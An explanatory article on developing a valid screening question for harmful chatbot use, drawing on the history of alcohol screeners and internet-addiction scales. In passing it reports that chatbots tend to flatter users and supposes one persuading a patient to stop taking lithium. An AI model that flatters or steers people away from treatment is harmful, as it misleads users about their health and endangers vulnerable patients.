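# Building a valid clinical screening question for harmful chatbot use

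## What is a screening question, and why do clinicians want one for chatbot use?

A screening question is a short question that a clinician asks patients, in the same words each time, to find those who need a fuller assessment. Doctors already have such questions for drinking and depression. Some clinicians now want one for the use of AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people consult about their health, moods and relationships.

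In *Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how*, a two-page viewpoint published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in April 2026, Saba and Weeks (2026) urge clinicians to ask patients about their use of AI. In the opening paragraph, which the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026) reprints, they note that professional guidance mostly covers how clinicians themselves should use AI, and they argue that clinicians "already have the skills these conversations require". NPR's account of the paper, which ran as Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question*, lists AI use with sleep, diet, exercise and alcohol as something to ask about routinely. Shaddy Saba, who teaches social work at New York University, said more mildly that asking about AI use implies no judgment of it, just as asking about substance use implies none.

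With alcohol, though, a doctor can follow the opening question with a short questionnaire that researchers have compared with full clinical interviews. Psychiatry has no widely adopted or standardized way of asking about chatbots, according to *The AWARE (AI Use, Why, Attachment, Reality and Risk, and Effect on Functioning) Framework* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians lack a screener (one question, or a few) that picks out harmful chatbot use, meaning use that damages a person's health, safety, relationships, work or study.

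### How many people use chatbots for support?

Many people use chatbots for emotional support, though the measured share depends on the survey question. About half of American adults use chatbots and 14% use them for companionship or emotional support, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature. The same report cites a figure from the UK's AI Security Institute: around a third of respondents had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. Wording may explain some of the gap, because someone who tried it once last spring counts in a question about the past year but may not think of emotional support as something they use chatbots for. Health information is a broader category, and KFF's *Poll: 1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) puts that use at 32% of US adults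 over a year.

The share of young people who seek mental health advice from AI seems to be rising. Saba and Weeks cite a figure of 13.1% of US youth, or more than 5 million people. KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults have sought mental health advice* (2026) reports on a later study in *JAMA Pediatrics*, which found a share of 19.2% among those aged 12 to 21, or about 8.2 million. The newest figure comes from a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, reported in the Ukrainian press in December 2026. It found that 34.1% had at some point asked generative AI for help with psychological problems, and 27% had done so in the past month. 24 Kanal's *Young people increasingly turn to AI instead of psychologists* (2026) compares this with 22.2% in 2024 and 24.1% in 2025. But the 22.2% looks like the figure Saba and Weeks give for 18- to 21-year-olds, so part of the rise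 may come from a change in age range.

People in distress turn to chatbots for support more than others do. Dorit Hadar Shoval's study surveyed 584 adults who already used generative AI (Gawel, November 2026, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*). They lived in Israel, according to Blizovsky's December 2026 report in the science magazine *Hayadan*. The study's abstract, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, reports that 29.3% had turned to AI for emotional support or coping advice, including 47.0% of those in severe distress. The share of all adults would be lower, since the survey covered only AI users. The researchers also measured attachment style, a person's habitual way of relating to people close to them. Anxious attachment predicted little once they accounted for distress. People who tend to keep others at a distance used AI for support less, even when they were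 distressed.

The University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) reports similar evidence from a survey of 2,020 students at one British university. A quarter had used AI for their mental health in the previous six months, as had more than a third of those with very low wellbeing. Because the survey covered only one university and only 9.1% of invited students took part, the exact shares deserve little weight.

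It is unclear whether chatbot use leads to psychiatric symptoms or symptoms lead people to use chatbots. In the survey of 18- to 24-year-olds, recent users had 2.29 times the adjusted odds of reporting clinically significant symptoms of depression, but the researchers noted that people who already have symptoms may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, an August 2026 literature review, concludes that nobody has established a causal link between chatbot use and psychiatric deterioration. A screening question that asks only about use will pick up a disproportionate number of distressed people, whether or not the chatbot is harming them.

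Clinicians are seeing more patients use AI for support, and many are worried. In October, Newton (2026) reported in *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* that 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists polled by the British Psychological Society had seen a 49% rise over twelve months in the number of patients using AI for support. About 80% feared that clients were becoming too reliant on it, and 76% said it was hurting clients' wellbeing. These are practitioners' impressions of their own clients, and people whom a chatbot has helped may never see a practitioner. In the United States, 77% of psychologists in an American Psychological Association survey said that their patients use AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI as a second therapist*. The association invited more than 22,000 psychologists and received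 1,242 responses, under 6%, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer.

Patients often don't mention their chatbot use. Nearly two-thirds of the young users in the *JAMA Pediatrics* study had told no one. Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, told NPR that people tell chatbots things they fear others would judge them for, including suicidal thoughts. A clinician who waits for patients to raise the subject will usually hear nothing, which is probably the best argument for a routine question.

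Users' satisfaction with chatbots is weak evidence of benefit. Nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, according to a survey of 3,488 adults reported in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). But HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots for mental health advice* (2026) reports that researchers on the *JAMA Pediatrics* study warned that good ratings may reflect a chatbot's tendency to flatter. A screener that asked "is it helping?" would miss a patient who is content with a chatbot but worse off for using it.

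### Conversation, screening and diagnosis

Saba and Weeks propose a conversation. Saba suggests telling the client that many people now use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support, then asking, "Is that the case for you? Have you tried that?" The therapist then asks what the client found helpful and what was unhelpful or problematic. No answer counts as positive or negative, and the therapist uses whatever comes up. For example, if a client says they rehearse arguments with a chatbot instead of talking to their spouse, the therapist learns something about the marriage.

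The AWARE framework is a more structured version of the same thing. Hudon and colleagues suggest 28 questions in five groups: what the patient uses, why, how attached they feel, whether AI has affected their beliefs or safety, and how it has changed their daily life. They include a sample note for the file of an imagined patient who spends one to two hours a day with ChatGPT for emotional support and problem solving, and feels understood by it. The patient also copes better with anxiety and reports no trouble with work, friends or study. A conversation can establish all of this, but a single question about hours or about feeling understood would have flagged this patient's use as a problem.

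A screener is much cruder. It has fixed wording, fixed answer options and a rule for which answers count as positive, and a positive result means only that the patient should be assessed further. Hudon and colleagues state that AWARE is not a screening instrument, and they want clinicians to adjust the depth of questioning to the patient instead of applying AWARE to everyone. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* (2026) proposes another guide for clinicians, GUIDE, and describes it as unvalidated.

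Clinicians also need a screener, largely because few appointments have room for 28 questions on one topic and clinicians do not reliably know which few to pick. The Anxiety and Depression Association of America (ADAA) describes clinicians who were curious about patients' AI use but often failed to ask how much patients used it and in what pattern. It argues that clinicians need to know which questions help to tell benign use from concerning use. ADAA is therefore asking for a sorting question, which goes further than the viewpoint in *JAMA Psychiatry* does.

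Diagnosis is a clinician's judgment that a patient has a recognized disorder, normally based on criteria in the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR or the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Neither manual contains a chatbot disorder. The nearest entries concern video games. ICD-11 recognizes gaming disorder, while DSM-5-TR lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs more study. The Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members about the most alarming chatbot cases, popularly called "AI psychosis", in which delusions develop in long exchanges with a chatbot. Most of the experts rejected AI psychosis as a separate diagnostic category, according to JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, though this was a small poll of an interested group, with 97 responses.

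There are no agreed criteria for chatbot addiction, so a positive answer cannot mean that the patient has it. The patient may turn out to have depression, a psychotic illness in which the chatbot plays some part, or a problem such as a failed exam but no disorder.

A clinic can easily slip from one of these activities into another. For example, it might print Saba's friendly opening question on an intake form and flag everyone who ticks yes. If the form asked about the past month and the clinic's patients resembled the 18- to 24-year-olds in the recent survey, it would flag 27 in every 100. Some of those patients would be in trouble, but the clinic couldn't tell from the form which ones.

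### How to tell whether a screener works

Researchers test how well a screener sorts people by comparing its answers with a reference standard, the best available independent way to decide who is a true case. For example, suppose 100 hypothetical patients answer a screener about chatbot use. The reference standard is a long interview with each patient, in which a clinician who has not seen the answers decides whether chatbot use is harming them.

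| | Interview finds harmful use | Interview finds no harmful use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Screener positive** | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| **Screener negative** | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Ten of the 100 patients are true cases, so the prevalence of harmful use in this group is 10%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the screener marks positive, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without harmful use that the screener marks negative, here 81 of 90, or 90%.

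A clinician with a positive result wants to know how likely it is that the patient is a true case. This probability is the positive predictive value, which here is 8 out of 17, or 47%. More than half of the flagged patients are false alarms, even though both of the earlier figures sound respectable, and the positive predictive value falls further as harmful use becomes rarer. Overall accuracy is no guide here, because the screener is right about 89 patients out of 100, while a clinician who ignored it and declared everybody fine would be right about 90.

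These figures also depend on the cutoff, the answer or score at which a person counts as positive. Suppose the screener is one question with the answers "never", "sometimes" and "often", and only "often" counts as positive in the table. If the clinic counts "sometimes" as well, it might catch 9 of the 10 true cases but also flag 27 of the 90 other patients. Sensitivity would rise to 90%, specificity would drop to 70%, and only a quarter of the positives would be true cases.

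All of this assumes that the interview identifies harm correctly. If the interviewer believes that two hours a night with a chatbot is harmful in itself, a question about hours will agree closely with the interview, and the table will show a good result even though the question detects long conversations rather than harm.

### What "valid" means

A screener is valid for a purpose when there is evidence that its score supports the decision based on it. The invented screener above might be good enough for deciding who gets ten more minutes of questions, since a false alarm only takes up ten minutes of the patient's time. But only 47% of the patients it flags have a chatbot problem, so it would be a terrible basis for telling a parent to take away a teenager's phone. It would also be a bad way to estimate how common the problem is, since it flags 17% of patients when the interviews found 10%.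 And evidence from adults in a psychiatric clinic would not settle how the question performs among students.

Consistency is a weaker property than validity, though it is often mistaken for it. Patients might give the same answer about their daily hours this week and next, and the answer might even be true, but it wouldn't show whether those hours harm them. Evidence for a screening decision has to include a comparison with people's actual condition, as in the table.

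Hudon and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has not been validated and that they drew its five domains from the literature without a formal development process. They propose that clinicians and patients first judge whether the domains cover what matters, and that researchers then test whether the framework is practical and improves the histories clinicians take. They would consider developing a standardized instrument only if those results are encouraging.

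## How were the short alcohol questionnaires built, and where did they fail?

Doctors who rely on their own impressions miss most patients with a drinking problem. *Screening for Alcohol Problems in Primary Care* (Fiellin, Reid and O'Connor, 2000) reviewed 38 studies and found that physicians using their own judgment identified only 18% to 44% of patients with alcohol abuse or dependence, though they rarely suspected anyone wrongly (specificity was 96% to 99%). Blood tests also did poorly. Fixed questions worked better. The best-known questionnaires got shorter over time, and by 2009 researchers were testing a single question.

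### CAGE

CAGE consists of four yes-or-no questions and takes its name from their key words. Has the patient ever felt they should *cut* down on their drinking? Have people *annoyed* them by criticizing it? Have they ever felt *guilty* about it? Have they ever had a drink first thing in the morning, an *eye-opener*, to steady their nerves or get rid of a hangover? Two or more yes answers usually count as a positive result.

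John Ewing and Beatrice Rouse at the University of North Carolina chose these four questions by elimination. According to *CAGE Questionnaire* (2003), an archived review of the instrument, they put a larger set of existing alcohol questions to 130 randomly chosen medical and surgical patients at one hospital. Physicians had diagnosed 16 of the patients as alcoholic, and their charts confirmed it. Ewing and Rouse then looked for the smallest set of questions that would separate those 16 from the other 114. This is a practical way to shorten a questionnaire, but 16 cases is very few. Missing one more case lowers the measured sensitivity by about six percentage points, and when many questions are tried on so few people, some will do well by luck.

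Mayfield, McLeod and Hall published a larger test in 1974. They gave CAGE to 366 patients, 99% of them men, within a week of admission to a psychiatric service. A team of clinicians from several disciplines then judged 39% of the patients to be alcoholic. CAGE missed too many of these patients with a cutoff of four yes answers, and worked better with a cutoff of two or three. The question about annoyance seemed to separate alcoholic from non-alcoholic patients less well than the other questions did.

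A psychiatric ward where two in five men are alcoholic is very different from a family doctor's waiting room. *Detecting alcoholism. The CAGE questionnaire* (Ewing, 1984), the *JAMA* paper that explained where the questions came from, used an even easier comparison. It compared 166 men from an alcoholism rehabilitation centre with 68 men in a general hospital who drank but were clearly not alcoholic. This left out the patients whom a doctor would find hard to classify, and almost any sensible question can separate the two extremes.

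Later studies suggest how much this matters. A 1994 study compared 40 alcoholics, of whom the men drank at least 80 grams of alcohol a day, with 81 people who drank no more than about 20 grams. A cutoff of one yes answer on CAGE had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 92%. In 1991, Buchsbaum and colleagues tested CAGE on 821 ordinary outpatients in Virginia against a structured diagnostic interview, and the same cutoff had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 81%. False alarms among people without the condition were therefore 19%, compared with 8% in the 1994 study. With a cutoff of two yes answers, sensitivity among the outpatients was 74% and specificity was 91%.

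### AUDIT and the move to risky drinking

Ewing and Rouse had looked for alcoholics. By the 1990s, many researchers wanted to find people whose drinking had not yet become that severe, partly because a short talk with a doctor seemed able to help them (Cherpitel, 1997, *Brief Screening Instruments for Alcoholism*). Whether screening improves health is a separate and harder question. Researchers also wanted to screen for milder problems because doctors often notice severe ones through their effects, but usually miss milder ones unless somebody asks.

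The World Health Organization (WHO) distinguishes hazardous drinking, which puts a person at risk, from harmful drinking, which is already causing physical or psychological damage. Alcohol dependence is another condition, with signs such as withdrawal symptoms and failed attempts to cut down. Harmful drinking is the closest equivalent to harmful chatbot use as defined in the first section.

This change of target required different questions, because CAGE finds very heavy drinkers much more easily than moderately heavy ones. A man who drinks six beers every Saturday, feels fine about it and has friends who do the same can truthfully answer no to all of CAGE. In one study of patients over 60, CAGE had a sensitivity of only 14% for drinking above the recommended weekly limits. An earlier study with younger patients found a sensitivity of 84%, but it counted only people who drank more than 64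 grams of alcohol a day, which over a week is more than twice the American limit for men. Age therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The WHO's questionnaire, the Alcohol Use Disorders Identification Test (AUDIT), therefore asks about the drinking itself. It has ten questions, each scored from zero to four. Three cover how often and how much a person drinks. The other seven cover signs of dependence, such as being unable to stop drinking once started, and common problems.

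John Saunders and colleagues reported the main test of AUDIT in 1993, with patients from doctors' offices, hospital clinics and health centres in six countries. They defined hazardous drinking as five or more drinks a day for men and three or more for women, and harmful drinking as medical, domestic or social problems or injuries caused by alcohol. With a cutoff of eight points, AUDIT had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 78% for hazardous drinking. For harmful drinking, the figures were 95% and 85%.

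Other researchers used the same cutoff with different definitions of risky or heavy drinking and found sensitivities of only 51% to 59%, with specificities of 91% to 96%. The definitions probably account for some of the difference, since five drinks a day is heavier drinking than 15 a week and easier to detect. The design of the 1993 study may also have made the questionnaire look better than it is. Fiellin and colleagues found no report that the assessors were blind to patients' AUDIT answers, and not every screened patient received the full assessment.

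AUDIT also had an advantage because it asks how much people drink, which is what the reference standard uses to define hazardous drinking. Fiellin and colleagues give this as the reason AUDIT is better than CAGE at finding hazardous and harmful drinkers. Some of the agreement between AUDIT and the reference standard comes from the same patient giving roughly the same answer twice. This isn't a serious flaw when the amount itself matters, as it does for future risk of liver disease.

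The short alcohol questionnaires were worse at detecting harm without dependence than at detecting dependence. *Screening for harmful substance use in emergency departments* (Moe, Koh and colleagues, 2024) includes a Polish study of 1,492 patients in which AUDIT found 94% of dependent men and 100% of dependent women, but only 59% of the men and 37% of the women with alcohol abuse or harmful drinking. A four-question screener tested in California found 93% of people with dependence and 55% of those with abuse or harmful drinking. These results are discouraging for detecting harmful chatbot use, because many of the patients concerned may have nothing resembling dependence.

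### From ten questions to three, and then one

Ten questions are still a lot for a busy clinic, so in 1998 Bush and colleagues tested whether the first three would be enough. This version, the AUDIT-C, asks how often a person drinks, how many drinks they have on a typical drinking day, and how often they have six or more on one occasion. The participants were 393 men, most of them over 60, at general medical clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers compared the men's answers with a detailed interview about consumption and a diagnostic interview for alcohol abuse and dependence. The study was one of very few to meet all of Fiellin and colleagues' standards for design and reporting.

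| | Heavy drinking: sensitivity | Heavy drinking: specificity | Current abuse or dependence: sensitivity | Current abuse or dependence: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full AUDIT, cutoff of eight** | 59% | 91% | 71% | 85% |
| **AUDIT-C** | 98% | 57% | 90% | 45% |
| **Third question alone** | 79% | 79% | 81% | 69% |

The AUDIT-C missed almost no heavy drinkers, but it also flagged 43% of the men who were not drinking heavily. The full AUDIT had the opposite problem, missing two in five heavy drinkers. Part of this difference comes from where the researchers set the cutoffs, so it doesn't show that three questions contain more information than ten. *Impact of system-level changes and training on alcohol screening and brief intervention* (Johnson, Seale and colleagues, 2013) reports that US studies using a cutoff of four points have put the AUDIT-C's sensitivity at 76% to 86% and its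 specificity at 72% to 80%. Perhaps more surprisingly, the single question about heavy-drinking occasions in the last row performed quite well compared with both longer versions.

In 2009 Smith and colleagues tested such a question by itself on 286 primary care patients, most of whom identified as Black or African American. The interviewer first asked whether the patient sometimes drank alcohol, then asked those who did how many times in the past year they had drunk five or more drinks in a day, or four or more for women. An answer of one or more counted as a positive result. The question had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 79% for unhealthy alcohol use, which includes risky drinking as well as alcohol disorders. The AUDIT-C did about equally well in the same patients, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' summary, *Screening Tools for Unhealthy Alcohol Use*.

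For a current alcohol use disorder, though, specificity fell to 67%, meaning that a third of the patients without a disorder had a positive result. This is to be expected, since many people without a disorder sometimes have five drinks on one occasion.

Other single questions have done much worse. In a Swedish study of 898 hospital outpatients, a question about weekly consumption had a sensitivity of 12%, while one about heavy-drinking episodes had a sensitivity of 69%. Both had a specificity of 91%. Asking people whether they have ever had a drinking problem finds 40% to 70% of cases. In 1988 Cyr and Wartman combined that question with one about when the patient last had a drink, and reported a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 90%. Researchers who tested the pair elsewhere found sensitivities of 48% and 53%.

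The successful question asks people to count a specific kind of event, so they don't have to average their drinking over a typical week or decide whether they have a problem. I suspect many patients make mistakes on those two tasks, or find it easiest to give a comfortable answer there.

### How much the results vary

Across the studies that Fiellin and colleagues reviewed, AUDIT's sensitivity for risky or harmful drinking ran from 51% to 97%, and its specificity from 78% to 96%. For abuse and dependence, CAGE's sensitivity ran from 43% to 94%, and its specificity from 70% to 97%. A range like CAGE's sensitivity is too wide to be much use to a clinician, because it runs from missing one problem drinker in 17 to missing more than half.

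The better studies found lower sensitivity. Only 12 of the 34 studies in which blinding was relevant reported that the person making the diagnosis did not know the screening answers. When Fiellin and colleagues kept only studies that had blinded the assessors and given everyone the full assessment, AUDIT's sensitivity fell to between 57% and 59%, and CAGE's to between 43% and 77%. Very few studies met both criteria, and the two for AUDIT both came from clinics for older male veterans, so the lower figures may partly reflect who was in the studies.

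Twenty-five years later, the results are much the same. *Screening instruments to detect problematic alcohol use among adults in hospitals* (Bisschop, de Jonge and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies, including the Swedish one. With a cutoff of eight, AUDIT had a sensitivity of 75% to 97% among inpatients and a specificity of 84% to 91%. With a cutoff of two, CAGE had a sensitivity of 45% to 94% and a specificity of 65% to 100%. The 20 studies used 22 instruments, 12 descriptions of problem drinking and six reference standards, so it is hard to tell whether a poor result came from the questions or from the definition.

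Some of the good results in the review are also less impressive than they look. In the Swedish study, the AUDIT-C had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 88%, but the reference standard was the full AUDIT, which contains the same three questions. The study therefore shows that the three questions give similar results to the full ten, but not that either version identifies people with a drinking problem.

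Bisschop and colleagues still recommend AUDIT for hospitals. AAFP's *Why Medications for AUD Should Be as Popular as GLP-1 Agonists* reports that a 2024 review in *JAMA* found it the most useful tool for identifying alcohol use disorder in adults. That seems fair, since the alternatives are mostly worse. But a good, very short alcohol screener can realistically be expected to score about 80% on both measures, well below what the first trials reported.

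Matching Smith's single question would be a considerable achievement for a chatbot screener. Among the 100 hypothetical patients in the first section, ten of whom had harmful use, it would correctly flag about eight but also wrongly flag about 19, so only three in ten positives would be true cases.

### The order of the questions and the period they cover

Steinweg and Worth found in 1993 that CAGE became much less sensitive when the interviewer began by asking how much the patient drank. Fagbemi (2011), in *What is the best questionnaire to screen for alcohol use disorder*, cites their paper for the point that patients tend to reveal less after direct, closed questions about quantity and frequency. A patient who has just said "a couple of beers" is probably reluctant to contradict that answer by admitting to guilt or morning drinking.

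This is awkward for clinics, because asking about quantity first feels natural and many intake forms do it. It also means that a sensitivity figure describes the whole procedure, including whatever comes before the screener. A clinician who opened with "How many hours a day do you use ChatGPT?" might get more guarded answers to every question after it. Nobody knows whether this happens with questions about chatbot use, but it would be easy to test.

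CAGE also cannot separate past drinking problems from current ones, because all four questions ask whether something has *ever* happened. A woman who stopped drinking 20 years ago may still score four. In *Variations on the CAGE alcohol screening questionnaire*, Bradley, Kivlahan and colleagues (2001) tested a version that asked about the past year instead. They gave it to 227 male veterans, average age 66, and used interviews to establish who had drunk hazardously in the past year or had an alcohol disorder. Specificity rose from 59% to 82%, but sensitivity fell from 77% to 57%.

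The loss of sensitivity is surprising because the interviews also partly covered the past year. Perhaps men who had been drinking heavily for decades had felt guilty or noticed complaints long ago but no longer did. In the same study, a question about how often the men had six or more drinks on an occasion had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 83%, better than either version of CAGE. But the men answered it as part of a longer questionnaire, so the study did not test it alone.

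Chatbots are too new for 20-year-old problems, but a lifetime question could still pick up a bad month in 2024 that is long over.

### Who the questions miss

Cherpitel notes that researchers developed and tested many alcohol screeners, including CAGE, on known alcoholics, mostly white men. She describes a study of 1,330 emergency patients in Mississippi, all current drinkers, that compared four screeners with the diagnostic criteria for dependence or harmful drinking. All four were more sensitive for men than for women. AUDIT detected 93% of the men who met the criteria but only 72% of the women. Lowering the cutoff raised sensitivity for women with little loss of specificity, but for men it mainly added false positives.

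In another study, at a family practice centre, CAGE's sensitivity ranged from 21% to 69% depending on patients' sex and ethnic group. AUDIT's sensitivity was higher in the same patients, at 70% to 92%, though a gap of 22 points is still large. An average over all patients would have hidden both gaps. Bisschop and colleagues wanted to find the best screener for adults in general, so they left out studies that reported results only for men and women separately. Their review therefore provides little evidence about these differences between groups.

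One cause is item bias, which occurs when people from different groups who have the same condition are not equally likely to say yes to a question. In 1997, Volk and colleagues checked each CAGE question for this bias and found that the share of patients answering yes varied by race and sex as well as by question. Of the patients with an alcohol disorder, 63% said yes to the question about cutting down, but only 21% said yes to the one about morning drinking.

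In a Canadian study of 1,334 family practice patients, women were more likely than men to say yes to a CAGE question despite having had no heavy drinking days in the past month, while men were more likely to have had such days and answer no to every question. Women may feel guilty, or hear criticism, at a level of drinking that nobody remarks on in a man. A question about guilt or criticism measures the attitudes of the people around the patient as well as the patient's behaviour. The same could easily happen with chatbots, because a teenager whose parents hate AI will hear more complaints than one whose parents use it all day.

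Alcohol questionnaires also often miss older patients. In a study of 120 male veterans aged 65 or over, AUDIT's sensitivity was 33% and CAGE's was 63%. A simpler question can fail too. In *Preoperative evaluation of alcohol consumption in older patients*, Guttenthaler, Wittmann and Menzenbach (2025) asked surgical patients aged 60 and over in Bonn whether they drank alcohol every day, and 668 of them also completed the AUDIT-C. Of the 173 whose AUDIT-C scores indicated moderate to high consumption, 94 had said they did not drink daily. The AUDIT-C is not a reference standard, but many of these patients could plainly answer no because the question asked only about daily drinking.

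Researchers tried to fix these gaps by selecting the five questions that worked best across groups in the Mississippi data. They called the result the Rapid Alcohol Problems Screen. One question asks whether the person has failed to do what was normally expected of them because of drinking, and another asks whether they have lost friends over it. In the original sample, the screen identified 84% of the women and 93% of the men who had a drinking problem.

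The questionnaire then did well in a second sample of 1,429 emergency patients in California, finding at least 90% of dependent women in each of three ethnic groups. But it was less sensitive for African-American patients in California than in Mississippi, and more sensitive for white patients. Cherpitel thinks this may be because 85% of the patients in the sample the researchers used to choose the questions were African-American. Researchers can find such differences only by testing a second sample, and Ewing and Rouse could not have found them with their 16 patients.

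### What happens in an ordinary clinic

Most accuracy figures come from studies in which researchers asked the questions. In Moe and colleagues' review of 33 emergency department studies, research staff did the screening in 21 and physicians on duty in one. Patients may be more open with a researcher who promises confidentiality than with a nurse who will enter the answer in their medical record.

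The best-known failure was in the US veterans' health system, which made yearly AUDIT-C screening a performance measure, backed it with computer reminders and financial incentives, and reached 93% of outpatients. In 2011, Bradley and colleagues compared the clinics' results with a mailed survey and found that the clinics had missed many patients who screened positive on the survey. The questions were the same, but in the clinic someone asked them aloud, while at home patients filled in a form.

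Johnson and colleagues saw related problems in a family medicine clinic in Georgia, where patients completed the AUDIT-C on paper once a year. At the start, 4.4% screened positive, compared with a national estimate of 28% for unhealthy drinking. The clinic then had nurses also ask the single question at every visit. Six weeks later, 22.9% of patients were positive on either screener. By six months, nurses were asking only 45% of patients, down from 71%, and 14% of those asked answered positively, down from 22%.

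Each sample had only about 90 patients, so these figures are rough. Johnson and colleagues suggest that nurses may have softened the wording because patients disliked being asked every time, or that patients had learned which answer led to another questionnaire. Both explanations are plausible, and neither problem would show up in a validation study where each patient answers once.

A paper form did badly in Georgia but a mailed form did well among veterans, so it's hard to say that writing is always better than speech. Privacy, repetition and what patients expect to happen after they answer may matter more than whether the questions are written or spoken.

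### The missing standard drink

Alcohol researchers could ask about amounts because alcohol comes in a countable unit. In the United States, a standard drink is 14 grams of alcohol, roughly a 12-ounce beer or a 5-ounce glass of wine, but the researchers who validated AUDIT used a 10-gram drink. Six of those contain 60 grams, a little over four American drinks, so Johnson and colleagues' clinic changed "six or more" to "four or more" in the third question.

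The full questionnaire now has an American version. AHRQ's *Screening and Behavioral Counseling Interventions to Reduce Unhealthy Alcohol Use* (2025), a draft review for the US Preventive Services Task Force, found only two studies of this version's accuracy, both in college students. Still, the correction for drink size is known, because standard drinks can be converted by their grams of alcohol.

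Chatbot use has no unit comparable to a gram of alcohol. Researchers can count hours, messages or days, but an hour of use doesn't contain a fixed amount of anything harmful. One person might spend four hours a day getting help with code and be perfectly well, while another might be persuaded in a single ten-minute exchange to stop taking lithium. Counting hours or messages would make the programmer look like the worse case.

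Alcohol researchers also know roughly how the dose relates to harm. AHRQ cites a 2023 meta-analysis that found no significant increase in deaths among people drinking up to 44 grams a day, about three American drinks, but a clear increase from 45 grams upwards. The risk of death rose at lower amounts in women, and the risk of liver disease and several cancers rises from about 25 grams a day. Drinking limits are based on evidence, but the exact numbers are partly a matter of policy. US guidance allows men under 65 up to 14 drinks a week, while a 2025 Danish study, *Validation of the alcohol use disorders identification test*, used a national limit of ten.

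This is why the single alcohol question can work without asking about harm. Having five drinks in a day is risky whether or not the patient minds. The chatbot version might be "How many times in the past year have you used a chatbot for more than four hours in a day?", but there is currently no evidence that four hours is more dangerous than two, or that either is dangerous.

Finally, alcohol had an accepted diagnosis. Under DSM-5, a person has alcohol use disorder if they meet at least two of 11 criteria, which researchers can check with standard interviews. This did not bring full agreement, as the 12 descriptions and six reference standards in Bisschop and colleagues' review show. Still, a researcher with a new alcohol questionnaire can choose among established definitions, while one with a new chatbot questionnaire has to invent a definition first.

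For now, a chatbot screener would have to ask about consequences, as CAGE and the Rapid Alcohol Problems Screen do, because it can't copy the AUDIT-C or the single question. "Have you failed to do what was normally expected of you?" needs no standard unit, and it works for chatbot use as well as drinking, whether the patient has neglected homework or a job. But patients have to notice the failure and connect it with the chatbot, and some of those in the most trouble may do neither.

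## How were the internet-use scales built, and why did they count so many ordinary users?

Researchers trying to measure harmful internet use in the 1990s had no unit comparable to the standard drink and no accepted diagnosis. Most took the criteria for gambling or drug addiction and replaced the bets or the drug with the internet. This meant they didn't have to define the harm themselves, and it explains much of what went wrong later.

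The psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg reportedly coined "Internet Addiction Disorder" in 1995, when he posted satirical criteria for it on a psychology bulletin board, according to *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. He later told the *New Yorker* that it was ridiculous to medicalize every behaviour. Also in 1995, the American psychologist Kimberly Young began to study addictive internet use in earnest, and many later scales are based on her questions.

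| Scale | Number of questions | Where the questions came from | Where the cutoff came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Young's questionnaire** | 8 | Gambling criteria | The number required for gambling |
| **Internet Addiction Test** | 20 | Young's questionnaire and earlier research on compulsive users | Differs from study to study |
| **Compulsive Internet Use Scale** | 14 | Criteria for gambling and dependence | Student surveys, for the Lithuanian version |
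| **Chen Internet Addiction Scale** | 26 | Symptoms of addiction and related problems | Psychiatrists' interviews |
| **Internet gaming disorder scales** | Usually 9 | DSM-5 gaming criteria | Often the number required in DSM-5 |
| **Social Media Disorder Scale** | 9 | The same kinds of symptom | Patterns in the scale's own answers |
| **PRIUSS-3** | 3 | An 18-question scale | Scores on the 18-question scale |

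### From gambling to the Internet Addiction Test

*Internet Addiction Test (IAT)* (Young, 2017), the manual for Young's later test, reprints the eight questions she started with. The first five ask whether a person is preoccupied with the internet, needs more and more time online to feel satisfied, has repeatedly failed to cut back, feels restless or low when trying to, and stays online longer than intended. The other three ask whether the person has put a relationship, job or education at risk, lied about their use, or gone online to escape problems or a bad mood. People answered about the past six months, leaving out use for work or study. Anyone who said yes to five or more questions counted as dependent.

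DSM-IV, the American diagnostic manual of the time, also required five criteria for pathological gambling, though from a list of ten. The criteria mean something different when applied to internet use. A gambler who needs larger and larger stakes is losing more and more money, so the symptom is itself a harm. Wanting more and more time online isn't necessarily harmful, because the person may be losing sleep or may have fallen in love with someone in another city.

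Beard and Wolf pointed out in 2001 that people could meet the first five criteria without any impairment in their daily lives. They proposed requiring all five, plus at least one of the other three. This rule was much stricter, but one of the other three was going online to escape a bad mood, so a person could still qualify without any harm to their life. In 2003 Shapira and colleagues proposed criteria that required significant distress or impairment and excluded people whose heavy internet use occurred only during manic episodes.

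By then Young had expanded her questionnaire into the Internet Addiction Test, which asks people to rate 20 statements from one to five. Some of the statements concern problems at work or with other people. In her manual, she describes the test as the most widely used internet addiction scale in the world and recommends it to clinicians and to employers for checking job candidates.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a high score. *Prevalence of Internet addiction and its associated factors among female students*, from Saudi Arabia, treats anything from 20 to 49 as normal. *The role of internet addiction and academic resilience*, a study of high school students in Tehran, counts a score above 40 as dependence, while *Personality traits of university students with smartphone addiction* cites a cutoff of 46 for the Persian version. A student who scores 48 would be normal in the first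 study and addicted by the other two rules. (The third study scores each answer from zero, so its totals aren't quite comparable.)

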